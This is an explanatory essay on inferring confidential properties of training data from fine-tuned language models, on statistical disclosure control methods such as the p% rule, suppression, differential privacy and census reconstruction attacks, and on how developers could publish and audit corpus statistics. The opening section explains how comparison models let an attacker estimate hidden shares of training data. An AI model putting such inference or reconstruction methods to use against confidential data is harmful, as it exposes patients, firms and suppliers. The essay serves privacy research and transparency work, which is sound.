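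Property inference means working out an aggregate fact about training data from the trained model. Researchers had mostly studied it in other kinds of models until Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested it on language models in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* They fine-tuned models on patient-doctor conversations and tried to recover facts such as the share of patients who were female or had a certain type of illness. A hospital might want to keep such facts secret even if no individual patient could be identified.

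The first of two methods was to have the model generate many conversations and count how many had the property. With 1,000 conversations and a share near 50%, the margin of error from sampling is about three percentage points. The share in the generated conversations may also be higher or lower than the share in the training data.

The second method corrects for that with comparison models, which the researchers trained on similar data with known shares. From these models' output, they learned how the frequency of certain words changed with the share. Suppose that comparison models trained on 30%, 50% and 70% female patients use those words in 24%, 38% and 52% of their answers. If the target model uses them in 45%, its training data was probably about 60% female. Using the 45% itself as the estimate would put the share about 15 points too low.

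Generating samples worked when the model had learned to write whole conversations. Comparison models were more useful when the model had learned to write only the doctor's answers and the property appeared mainly in the patient's questions. Such a model had little training in writing questions, but its answers still reflected them.

Using comparison models to study a pretraining corpus would be much harder. The researchers had their targets' starting models and similar data, and fine-tuning is cheap. Someone studying a commercial model would have neither its architecture nor its data, and would have to pretrain several models. By Ettinger and colleagues' cost estimate, even three comparison models the size of the largest Olmo 3 would cost more than $8 million. Smaller ones would be cheaper, but the relationship between shares and word frequencies might change with model size.

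Someone who can sample a model that much can usually test its dispositions without first estimating anything about the corpus. The estimates may be more useful for checking what developers disclose. The European Commission says the AI Office may verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly. If a company described its training text as mostly English but its base model wrote Chinese half the time when given an empty prompt, the Office would have good reason to ask for the records.

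## How do statistical agencies publish totals while protecting the records beneath them?

Statistical agencies look for figures that would reveal too much about one person or firm, then withhold them, make them less detailed or change them slightly. They then check that nobody can recover the originals by combining the published figures. Statisticians call these methods disclosure control. AI developers who cite trade secrets when they withhold their data mixtures face a similar conflict between openness and confidentiality, but agencies have decades of practice at publishing totals from confidential business surveys.

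An invented table of business turnover shows how the methods work. The figures are in millions of euros, with the number of firms in brackets.

| Region | Mining | Printing | Food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 (3) | 260 (14) | 340 (22) | 700 (39) |
| South | 180 (9) | 150 (11) | 270 (18) | 600 (38) |
| East | 120 (7) | 190 (10) | 290 (16) | 600 (33) |
| Total | 400 (19) | 600 (35) | 900 (56) | 1,900 (110) |

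Each turnover figure is a cell. The agency has promised not to reveal any single firm's turnover, and it is most likely to break that promise by accident in northern mining, which has three firms. Firm A has a turnover of 70, B has 24 and C has 6.

### How a total can reveal a record

If A were the only mine in the North, the cell would be A's turnover, and anyone who knew the local industry could read it off. If A and B were the only two, each could subtract its own turnover from the total and get the other's exactly. With three firms, B can still subtract its own 24 from the total of 100 and conclude that A's turnover is at most 76, which is only 9% above the true figure.

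Competitors are the main disclosure risk because they tend to know which firms are in a table cell, according to *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025). Even a total that covers many firms can expose one of them. In one of the chapter's examples, a region has 51 mining firms but one accounts for 99% of the turnover, so the total is nearly that firm's own figure. A firm that fears exposure may refuse to answer the next survey or give false figures, so weak protection can eventually make the statistics less accurate.

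In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius distinguished three ways in which published data can reveal something about an individual, summarised in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026). Identity disclosure means linking a record to a particular person or firm, such as recognising A in an anonymous list of mines because no other mine is so large. Attribute disclosure means learning a fact about someone, with or without finding their record. If all 11 printers in the South made a loss, anyone who knows of a printer there knows that it made a loss. Inferential disclosure means guessing a fact more accurately than before, for instance because 10 of the 11 made a loss. In *The future of statistical disclosure control*, Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) consider the distinction between attribute and inferential disclosure false, since errors in the data mean that no attribute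 disclosure is ever quite certain.

Dalenius hoped that a published database would reveal nothing about an individual that people couldn't learn without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork later proved that no useful database can meet that standard. For example, if a rival already knows that a mine abroad has twice the average turnover of northern mines, and the agency publishes the northern total and the number of firms, the rival can calculate that the foreign mine's turnover is about 67, even though the agency never collected data on it.

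Agencies therefore need a narrower definition of disclosure. *Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (Hawes, Brassell and colleagues, 2025) counts an inference as a disclosure risk only if it relies on information from the person's own record. In the 2020 US Census, 90% of Maine's residents were non-Hispanic White, so anyone can guess a resident's race and ethnicity with 90% accuracy. The guess would be just as accurate for a resident the census had missed, so it doesn't rely on the resident's own record.

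### Rules for unsafe cells

Agencies use simple rules to find the cells that reveal too much. The table applies four versions to northern mining.

| Rule | A cell is unsafe if | Northern mining |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count of 3 | Fewer than 3 firms contribute | Safe (3 firms) |
| (1,90) dominance | The largest contribution exceeds 90% of the total | Safe (70%) |
| (2,90) dominance | The two largest contributions exceed 90% of the total | Unsafe (94%) |
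| p% rule with p = 10 | The total less its two largest contributions is smaller than 10% of the largest | Unsafe (6 is less than 7) |

Agencies usually require at least three firms in a cell, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. This rule prevents only exact disclosure, so it still allows agencies to publish a cell in which one firm can estimate another's turnover to within 9%.

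The (n,k) dominance rule marks a cell as unsafe if its n largest contributions make up more than k% of the total. Some agencies have used it with n = 1, but that doesn't account for what the second-largest firm knows. If the contributions are 50, 49 and 1, the cell passes with k = 90, yet the second firm can subtract its own 49 from the total of 100 and learn that the largest contributed at most 51.

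The p% rule is based on that calculation. With X for the total and x₁ and x₂ for the two largest contributions, a cell is unsafe if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

In northern mining, 100 − 70 − 24 = 6, and 10% of 70 is 7. Since 6 is less than 7, the cell is unsafe. B's estimate of 76 exceeds A's true turnover by the same 6, so the rule requires the best-placed competitor's estimate to be at least p% too high.

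A dominance rule with n = 2 also takes account of what B, the second-largest contributor, knows, but it tends to suppress cells that are safe to publish. To catch every cell that a 10% rule catches, its threshold k has to be 100 × 100/110, or about 90.9%. If the contributions are 50, 42 and 8, the top two make up 92% of the total, so this dominance rule marks the cell as unsafe. But B could only estimate the largest contribution at 58, which is 16% too high, so the 10% rule passes the cell. The handbook recommends the p% rule because it avoids this unnecessary suppression.

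Agencies have to keep p and k secret because competitors could use them to make better estimates. Suppose the contributions are 72, 20 and 8, which pass a 10% rule. The second-largest firm knows that the largest firm and the remainder add up to 80. If it also knows that the remainder must be at least 10% of the largest, it can lower its upper limit for the largest from 80 to 80/1.1, or 72.7, which is only 1% above the true figure.

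### Why suppressing one cell forces others

The agency could now suppress northern mining, which means leaving the cell blank. But a reader could still work out the value from the row total, because 700 − 260 − 340 = 100, so the agency has to blank another cell in the same row, such as northern printing. The reader could also use the mining column, where 400 − 180 − 120 = 100, so the agency has to blank southern mining too. The reader could then work out northern printing from its column, where 600 − 150 − 190 = 260, and use the row total to find northern mining again. The agency therefore has to blank southern printing as well.

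| Region | Mining | Printing | Food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | – | – | 340 | 700 |
| South | – | – | 270 | 600 |
| East | 120 | 190 | 290 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 900 | 1,900 |

The agency has withheld three safe cells to protect one unsafe one. These three blanks are called secondary suppressions. An outsider can now work out only that northern mining is between 0 and 280.

That range depends on which cells the agency leaves blank. If southern mining had been 2 instead of 180, the two blanks in the mining column would have added up to 102, so readers could have worked out that northern mining was at most 102. Agencies use software to find a set of blanks that leaves wide enough ranges while losing as little information as possible. They could avoid secondary suppression by not publishing totals, but the totals are usually the figures that matter most.

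A second table can undo this protection. If another office publishes printing turnover by region, including the 260 for the North, anyone can calculate northern mining turnover by subtraction. Hawes and colleagues warn that the combined risk from two such tables can be far greater than the sum of their separate risks.

### Rounding, coarser categories, swapping and noise

Rounding avoids the gaps that suppression leaves, but the published figures are no longer exact. If the agency rounds every figure to the nearest 100, a published 100 for northern mining could mean anything from 50 to 150, and B learns only that A has at most 126. An error of up to 50 hardly matters in the grand total of 1,900, but it is a third of the figure for southern printing.

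Rounded figures may also fail to add up. The South's figures become 200, 200 and 300, which add up to 700 instead of 600. Controlled rounding solves this by choosing all the rounded values together. Here, rounding southern printing down from 150 to 100 makes every row and column add up.

The agency could instead use coarser categories, for example by merging the North and South into one region with 280 for mining, 410 for printing and 610 for food. These figures are exact, but they don't give the North's figures separately. The agency has to merge the regions for every industry, because otherwise subtraction would again reveal the figure for northern mining.

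In record swapping, the agency alters the records before it produces any tables. Suppose it swaps the regions of B, which has a turnover of 24, and a southern mine with a turnover of 30. Turnover rises to 106 for northern mining and falls to 174 for southern mining, while total mining stays at 400. All the tables agree because they come from the same altered file.

The drawback is that users can't tell which figures are wrong, or by how much. The US Census Bureau swapped households between areas in its 2010 census and kept the details secret so that nobody could reverse the swaps. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, write that people were generally unaware that the data had been modified.

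Agencies can also add random noise to each cell. If they drew new noise for every request, a user could ask for the same figure 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the typical error to a tenth. The cell key method, which the second edition of the handbook covers, prevents this by adding the same noise each time the same cell is requested.

In this method, the agency gives every firm a permanent random number between 0 and 1. To produce a cell, software adds up the random numbers of the firms in it, keeps only the part after the decimal point as the cell's key, and looks up how much noise to add for that key. If firms A, B and C have the numbers 0.31, 0.84 and 0.52, the sum is 1.67 and the key is 0.67. The same three firms always produce the same key, so their cell gets the same noise in every table. But a total has its own key and its own noise, so the cells no longer add up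 to it exactly.

### How totals can give back the records

Every published figure limits what the underlying records could be. Suppose northern mining has three firms, A, B and C, from largest to smallest. The agency publishes their total turnover of 100, an average of 47 for the larger two, and an average of 15 for the smaller two. Readers can work out each firm's turnover from these figures, even though the agency published none of them individually. The larger two add up to 94, so C's turnover must be 6. The smaller two add up to 30, so B's must be 24 and A's must be 70.

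In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors don't prevent this kind of reconstruction if an agency publishes enough figures. Suppose the secret is which of 1,000 firms made a loss. The agency publishes the number of loss-making firms in every possible group of firms, with an error of at most 10 in each count. An attacker looks for a list of loss-making firms that matches every published count to within 10.

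Some firms may have made a loss without being on the attacker's list. The true number of losses in that group is the size of the group, while the list implies zero. The published answer is within 10 of both counts, so the group has at most 20 firms. By the same argument, at most 20 firms are on the list by mistake, so the attacker is wrong about at most 40 of the 1,000.

No agency could publish a figure for every possible group, because there are too many. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that figures for a manageable number of randomly chosen groups are enough to reconstruct most of the records, provided the errors are well below the square root of the number of records, which is about 32 for 1,000 records.

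The Census Bureau later tried to reconstruct individual records from its own 2010 tables. It had published more than 150 billion figures about 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person. Most of the tables covered individual census blocks, the smallest areas, some of which have only one resident. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, took 34 of the 180 sets of tables and searched for records of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity that would produce the same figures.

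In 70% of the blocks, they reconstructed every record perfectly, with ages grouped into 38 ranges. An attacker could confirm this without confidential data, because only one set of records fits the tables for those blocks. The blocks contain 97 million people, or 31% of the population, so they tend to have fewer people than average.

The reconstructed records came from the file the Bureau had already altered by swapping. To test whether they still revealed people's real answers, the researchers linked them to named people and checked the results against the original census responses. In the perfectly reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million particularly exposed people, all of whom differed from the most common race and ethnicity in their block.

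The reconstruction covers everyone and identifies their block. The Bureau would not have released such a file on purpose. When it published individual records from the 2010 census, it included only a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

### Availability, accuracy and confidentiality

Dinur and Nissim's result means that an agency has to consider how many figures it publishes as well as how accurate they are. Abowd and Hawes (2023), in *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation*, call this the triple tradeoff between availability, accuracy and confidentiality, in which an agency can do well on any two only at the expense of the third. To protect the records, it can publish a few exact totals or many inexact ones. If it publishes many exact totals, outsiders may be able to reconstruct the records.

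Suppression and coarser regions protect the turnover table by making less data available, while rounding, swapping and noise protect it by making the data less accurate. Most of these methods give the agency no way to measure how much each additional table reduces confidentiality. An agency can approve every table separately and still publish enough of them for someone to reconstruct the records.

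### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork and her colleagues introduced in 2006, provides such a measure. It limits how much any one record can change the probability of a published result. The definition compares a database D with another, D′, that differs from it by one record. A publishing method M satisfies differential privacy if, for every pair of such databases and every set of possible results S,

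Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At zero, the published results can't depend on the data. Larger values allow more accurate results but give weaker protection.

The standard way to protect a count or total is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is

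scale = sensitivity / ε

The sensitivity is the most that adding or removing one record could change the figure. A count of the firms in a cell has a sensitivity of 1, so with ε = 0.5 the noise scale is 2.

Suppose the agency publishes 4 as the number of northern mines when the true number is 3, so the noise is 1. If C had not been in the data, the true number would have been 2, and publishing 4 would have required noise of 2. With a scale of 2, each extra unit of noise is less likely by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, so the published result is 1.65 times as likely with C in the data as without it. A rival who had thought there was an even chance that C was in the data could now be 62% sure that it was, and no other result could make the rival surer.

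Privacy losses add up. If the agency publishes another count that includes C, also with ε = 0.5, the total loss is 1 and the rival could become up to 73% sure. An agency can therefore set a total privacy-loss budget and divide it among its publications. With a budget of 1, it could publish one count with an average error of 1 firm, or ten overlapping counts with an average error of 10 firms each. Losses don't add up across separate cells of one table, because each firm is in only one cell.

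Turnover is harder to protect than the number of firms because one large firm can account for most of a small cell, the same difficulty as with the p% rule. If a firm can have a turnover of up to 100, the sensitivity is 100, and with ε = 0.5 the average error is 200. That is about 11% of the grand total but twice the true figure for northern mining.

The guarantee holds no matter what else an attacker knows, even if the method is public. But it doesn't prevent general inferences like the one about Maine, which hardly depend on any one person's record.

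### The dispute over the 2020 Census

The Census Bureau protected its 2020 census with a system based on differential privacy. The system drew its noise from a bell curve instead of the Laplace distribution, so it satisfied a slightly relaxed version of differential privacy. Adopting the system set off a long argument about whether the Bureau had needed it.

Some critics doubted that the reconstruction was a real threat. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) guessed people's race and ethnicity by assuming everyone belonged to the largest group in their block. These guesses were right 75% of the time on average and covered 98% of people. The Bureau's attack, as first reported, was also right 75% of the time, but it covered 85% of people and required their age and sex as well as their address. Francis's guesses worked almost as well on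 data protected by the new method. Francis concluded that the Bureau had mistaken ordinary statistical inference for a breach of confidentiality. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper had made a similar case in 2021 by showing that a random reconstruction from national statistics could do roughly as well as the Bureau's.

Census Bureau researchers claimed that an attacker with accurate outside data could reidentify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. Muralidhar (2022) later objected, in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that each one matches people to different records.

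Abowd and colleagues' 2023 results partly answer both objections. Guessing the largest group is always wrong for people who don't belong to it, and the attack was 95% accurate for those people. Muralidhar's objection also fails for blocks where only one reconstruction fits. But the 3.4 million people are only about 1% of the population, and 69% of the population lives in blocks where the match wasn't perfect. An attacker would also need to know a person's correct age, sex and address. The threat seems real, but smaller than the figure of 179 million suggested.

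Nobody can say how often people have carried out such attacks. Jarmin and colleagues, most of whom were at the Bureau, point out that attackers have no reason to report their successes and that the Bureau generally doesn't confirm suspected breaches, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the old methods were safe.

Critics also objected to the loss of accuracy, which is greatest, relative to population, in small areas. Francis compared the original 2010 figures with a trial version that used the new noise. The standard deviation of the difference was 2.8 people in the smallest blocks and 4.0 in the largest. An error of three people hardly matters in a block of 1,000 but is a third of the population in a block of nine. Because the original figures already contained errors from swapping, the comparison measures how much the two versions differ, not how far either is from the truth.

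Joseph Hotz and colleagues called for a moratorium on differential privacy, arguing among other things that it prevents researchers from calculating an essentially unlimited number of statistics. Jarmin and colleagues reply that any method that protects confidentiality must do this, because data that answered every possible question accurately would be equivalent to the records themselves. They add that the Census Bureau published the code and trial data for the 2020 system, whereas users of the 2010 census could not measure the errors that swapping introduced.

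The dispute also depends on whether another method would have worked better. Abowd and colleagues compared the 2020 system with suppression and with stronger versions of swapping. They found that the alternatives either failed to protect the records or too badly damaged the figures states need to draw electoral districts. This is a better argument for the new system than the reconstruction alone, although many of the people who made the comparison worked for the Bureau.

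### The 2026 ban on noise

The US Department of Commerce sided with the critics of noise in June 2026, when its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The order makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers record swapping, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 method. The ban doesn't affect figures the Bureau has already published.

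Although the order gives accuracy as a primary aim, it classes rounding as coarsening, so an agency could round southern printing from 150 to 100 but couldn't add a random error of 5. Rounding does have the advantage that users know the largest possible error.

The Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups, where the noise also distorted the figures most. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the researcher Beth Jarosz warns that the Bureau may be unable to publish data on some rural communities. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users says it expects less privacy, less usable data or both.

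Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that on August 2, Bureau leaders told a statistics conference that they weren't discontinuing any products. Two days later, the Bureau announced that it was indefinitely delaying the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, a major source of local data. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, attributes the delay directly to the order. The Bureau expects to finish moving the survey to permitted methods by 2029 and plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

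## How would those methods work on a training corpus?

Developers could publish accurate totals for the main languages and kinds of source in a corpus without exposing any one website or supplier. The methods work much less well for small languages, where one publisher may have written most of the text. No published study appears to have applied disclosure control to the summary tables of a pretraining corpus, so the worked examples, remedies and proposed fields here are untested.

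### Whose secret is it?

A statistical agency knows whose records it has to protect, because people or firms filled in its forms. A training corpus is not collected through forms, so someone has to decide whose records to protect, and each choice leads to a different rule.

| What needs protection | What could expose it | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| A person mentioned in the text | Counts of documents that give a fact about them | Publish no counts for private individuals |
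| A document | A cell with only one or two documents | Require a minimum number of documents |
| A website | A cell that it dominates | Cap its contribution and add noise, or apply the p% rule to websites |
| A licensed supplier | A cell that it dominates, or a change between two tables | Apply the p% rule to suppliers, unless they consent |
| The developer's recipe | Accurate totals | Publish rounded figures or bands |

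People are the hardest to match to records. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob about her divorce. Bob then discusses it with someone else, so deleting Alice's whole conversation leaves her secret in Bob's other conversation. If 50 documents repeat it and the developer treats each document as a record, Alice's privacy loss could be 50 times the ε for one document. The danger to her comes from counts of names and facts, because a table of languages and sources reveals almost nothing about her.

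Protecting websites requires more noise than protecting documents, because a website can contribute far more text. A cap limits how much text each website contributes. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) addresses the same problem with emails from the energy company Enron, counting each sender as one unit. The median sender has 2 emails and the largest has 5,049, so a cap of 10 emails per sender would keep every email from most senders but only 0.2% of the largest sender's.

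A public website may not need this protection, since anyone can count its pages in Common Crawl. A licensed supplier has a better claim to it, because the size of its contribution may be a commercial secret. Protecting individual records doesn't keep the developer's recipe secret, because accurate totals would reveal it.

### A table of languages by source

Suppose a corpus of 10 trillion tokens has the following composition, in millions of tokens.

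| Language | News | Books | Other web pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 700,000 | 800,000 | 7,500,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Other large languages | 99,970 | 99,995 | 799,985 | 999,950 |
| One small language | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 800,000 | 900,000 | 8,300,000 | 10,000,000 |

To protect websites with differential privacy, the developer could count at most 10 million tokens from each one and set ε at 1. Adding or removing a website would then change the language totals by at most 10 million tokens combined, so Laplace noise with a scale of 10 million would be enough. That scale is 0.0001% of the corpus but a fifth of the small language's total. If the developer instead added noise to each cell and summed the cells in a row, the average error in the small language's total would be about 19 million tokens.

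The cap causes another error. Suppose website A supplies 25 million tokens of news in the small language, B supplies 4 million and C supplies 1 million. Another 20 websites each supply 1 million tokens of books and other pages. The cap removes 15 million of A's tokens before the developer adds any noise.

| Small language | True figure | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 50 million | 35 million |
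| Largest website's share | 50% | 29% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Equivalent number of equal websites | 3.8 | 8.9 |

Even without noise, the capped figures suggest that the language has more than twice as many effective sources as it really does. The cap can also distort the figures for large categories. Code makes up about 400 billion tokens of Olmo 3's training mix. If a similar amount came entirely from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, the cap would cut it to 10 million tokens, and the published mixture would show almost no code. For code, the developer would need to cap each project instead of the website.

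### The cells that agencies would withhold

If the developer doesn't add noise, it could apply the p% rule. The small language's news fails a 10% rule because subtracting A's and B's tokens from the total leaves 1 million, which is less than 10% of A's 25 million. It also fails the dominance rule with *n* = 3 and *k* = 70%, because all of it comes from three websites. *Producing Safe Tables* describes those values as a common choice.

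The developer would therefore blank that cell and another in the same row. Rounding the figures for the large languages to the nearest billion would stop readers from working out the cell from its column and would barely reduce accuracy.

But the blank cell matters most for predicting the model's opinions. The dominance rule withholds its figure because one publisher, A, wrote five sixths of the news in this language, and a reader would want to know that. If A is a state outlet, the model's answers about that government may depend heavily on A's text, as Waight and colleagues' experiments suggest.

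Official statistics on industry have the same conflict. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Concentration Ratios* (2006) reports that the four largest makers of breakfast cereal had 78.4% of the industry's shipments in 2002, with a Herfindahl index of 2,521.3 (0.25 on the scale used here). For cane sugar refining, which had 13 companies, it withholds both figures but publishes the share of the eight largest, 99.9%, so readers can work out that the four largest had at least half of that. High concentration doesn't always lead to suppression, since the report gives the share of the four largest companies in malt manufacturing, which was 91.4%.

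An index can also reveal an individual share, because the largest share must lie between the index and its square root. The index for the small language's news is 0.71, so A's share must be between 71% and 84%. If B knows the total and that there are only three websites, it can subtract its own share and solve for the other two exactly.

Publishing nothing and leaving outsiders to estimate concentration would be a mistake. The Federal Reserve (2023) compared official figures with estimates from Compustat, a database of company accounts. For the share of the four largest firms in broad industries, the two had a correlation of only 10% in 2002. Agencies publish a great deal despite the conflict. According to ITIF's *Still Insignificant* (2025), the latest US release covers 889 industries, including 42 in which four firms have at least 80% of the market.

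### Bands, names and auditors

A developer could publish a band for the index, such as below 0.10, 0.10 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.50, or above 0.50. The small language's news would be in the top band, so readers would learn that one website supplied more than half of that news. They wouldn't learn which website, so they couldn't tell whether it was a government newspaper or an independent one.

Naming public bodies would solve that problem when the dominant publisher is a government. The US Census of Governments, which covers about 90,000 governments, is a precedent. Its data are exempt from confidentiality because they are typically already in the public record, according to a presentation from FDLP (2023), the programme that supplies US government documents to libraries. An AI developer could likewise name state outlets and give their token counts.

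But naming A would leave 5 million tokens of news from only two websites, B and C, so the developer would have to combine them with another category. Combining them with other web pages gives a cell of 20 million tokens, which passes the p% rule. Naming public bodies still wouldn't reveal government-written text on private websites.

Private suppliers could agree to disclosure. In the UK, the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* allows tables that reveal information about a business if the business gives express written consent. AI developers could ask for this consent in their licensing contracts. Suppliers that compete for similar contracts may refuse.

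The last option is to give an auditor the full table and publish only the auditor's conclusions. This avoids suppression, but the public has to trust the auditor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using a trusted AI system to process sensitive data and output only a non-sensitive result. The paper estimated in June 2025 that this would take one to four years, and warned that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy.

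I would name public bodies, publish only ranges for private ones, and give the auditor the remaining details. The name of a state publisher is more useful for understanding a model's opinions about governments than a more precise index would be.

### Secrets about the whole corpus

Some developers may want to hide a total, such as how much of the text they licensed, but differential privacy isn't designed to do that. If 800 billion of the 10 trillion tokens are licensed, noise with a scale of 10 million would change the published share of 8% by only about 0.0001 percentage points on average, so readers would still learn it.

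Adding noise to every record separately doesn't hide the total either. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) explains that when the noise averages to zero, an attacker can still make an unbiased estimate of the dataset's mean. Differential privacy can protect groups of records too, but *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) notes that the results are generally useful only when the groups are small. Making it hard to tell whether the licensed share is 8% or 9% would take noise on the scale of 100 billion tokens, which is 2,000 times the amount of text in the small language.

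*QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) describes a different method, for organisations that want to release a collection of text while hiding a proportion, such as the share of tweets that favour a policy. A language model first labels each text's topic, stance and sentiment. The method uses similar public data to build a set of alternative mixtures of these labels, then randomly picks one of those closest to the true mixture. The language model then rewrites the texts to match that mixture, reusing relevant phrases from the originals. Changing only the stances wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could estimate the original ones from the topics and sentiments.

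They tested this on 3,000 tweets about political subjects, using a language model to label the released tweets and estimate the original shares. The estimates were almost exact when they released the original tweets, and remained close with two methods based on differential privacy. With QuanText, the average error rose from about 1 percentage point at the weakest setting to about 10 at the strongest. A combined usefulness score, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell from 0.85 to 0.77.

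The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Under ideal conditions, it limits how much the released text can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the share:

maximum factor = (number of candidate mixtures / number it picks from)^(1 + *c*)

Here *c* depends on how many categories the attributes have. At the strongest setting the ratio is 2, so for a dataset with only one attribute, where *c* is 0, the attacker's chance can at most double. For the tweets, *c* is 10, because both stance and sentiment depend on which of five topics a tweet is about. The attacker's chance could then grow by a factor of up to 2¹¹, or 2,048, which is too large to be very reassuring. The guarantee also assumes that the language model rewrites every text correctly. The case for QuanText on the tweets therefore rests on the experiments, which used only one kind of attack.

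QuanText rewrites text, so it wouldn't directly help a developer that publishes only a table. The developer could use the same idea to publish a mixture chosen at random from those near the true one. But a range that includes the true share, such as 5% to 15% licensed text, would also hide the exact share without giving readers a false one. The developer would need to round related figures too, because if nearly all the licensed text were news, an exact share for news would reveal much of what the range was meant to hide. Neither method would stop someone from estimating a share from the model, as Huang and colleagues did with fine-tuned models.

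### When a new model reveals a new supplier

Suppose one version of a model trains on 400 million tokens of licensed German news from 12 suppliers, and the next on 520 million tokens from 13. Both figures might pass the p% rule. But if the other suppliers' text hasn't changed, subtracting the first figure from the second shows that the new supplier provided 120 million tokens. If the developer and the supplier had announced their deal between the two versions, readers would know which supplier it was. A rival that also knew the total price could calculate the price per token.

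Hawes and colleagues list seven principles for a good disclosure system, one of which is tracking cumulative risk over time. To do that here, the developer would need to apply the p% rule to the change between versions as well as to each table. The change has only one contributor, so it fails the rule.

Rounding to one significant figure would help. The two versions would become 400 million and 500 million, and readers would learn only that the increase was between 0 and 200 million. The developer could also wait until several suppliers had joined before updating the figure.

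Differential privacy would provide a formal limit on what the tables disclose, but if ten model versions had to share a total ε of 1, the noise would have a scale of 100 million tokens, twice the size of the small language. This is a good reason to publish a new table only when the corpus has changed substantially.

### A short list of fields

Developers could keep most of this protection simple by publishing only a few figures. I would start with these.

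| Field | Unit | Precision | Protection | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain mixture, by training stage | Share of tokens seen | Nearest 5 percentage points | Rounding | Liu and colleagues found that performance on code changed above a share of about 20 to 25% |
| Size of each language | Unique tokens | One significant figure | Rounding; merge languages with very few sources | Prompting LLaMA-2-Chat in Arabic, of which it had seen little, made it resemble Egyptians less |
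| Source concentration in each language, for news and for all text | Herfindahl index | Four bands | Name public bodies but not private ones | Scripted Chinese news changed answers most in Chinese |
| Toxic text | Share of tokens flagged, with the classifier, its version and its threshold | Two significant figures | No breakdown by supplier | The threshold alone changed C4's rate from 2% to 39% |
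| Text about AI, by training stage | Tokens showing good behaviour and tokens showing bad behaviour | One significant figure | Rounding | In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the same share of text about AI had opposite effects |
| Synthetic text, by training stage | Tokens written by each named model | Nearest power of ten | Wide bands | Subliminal learning usually requires related models |

Rounding the mixture to the nearest 5 percentage points loses important detail. Olmo 3's shares of code and mathematical web pages, 6.9% and 2.6%, would both become 5%. Developers that don't consider the recipe a secret should give exact figures.

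I left out the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents because it varies too little between existing corpora to distinguish their models' opinions. The monofact rate has a stronger theoretical basis, but no one can reliably measure it on a full corpus. No field in the table would reveal 250 harmful documents.

### Checking the figures

A developer could publish false figures, so someone needs to check them, and the simplest way is to audit a random sample. Before the audit, the developer would publish hashes of its training files, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. The auditor would then choose passages at random, confirm that their files match the hashes, and label each passage. With 10,000 passages of equal length, the auditor could estimate a 7% share to within about half a percentage point, but the sample would be much too small to check rare items.

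Hashes alone don't show that the developer trained the model on those files. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed claims that link a list of dataset versions to an exact model file. Nobody can then attach the claims to a different model, but the developer could still sign a false list.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) checks the training itself. Its software records a hash of the data for each update and a compact fingerprint of the model before and after. It then replays a random sample of the updates to see whether they give the same result. On a model with 2 billion parameters, checking 1% of updates lengthened training by at most 19%. An auditor can also use the record to check whether a particular text was in the training data.

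If a developer used undeclared data in 500 updates, the chance that a check of 1% of updates would miss all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For a single update, the chance is 99%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of amounts large enough to poison a model, but they spread the undeclared data evenly through training. The fast version of their method also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the checking software.

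Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, would require less trust. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and model and proves that training on the data produced the model. An auditor can then request the result of any function of the data, which could include every share in the table of fields.

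The obstacle is cost. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the $2.75 million training run for the largest Olmo 3, the proof would cost nearly $3 billion.

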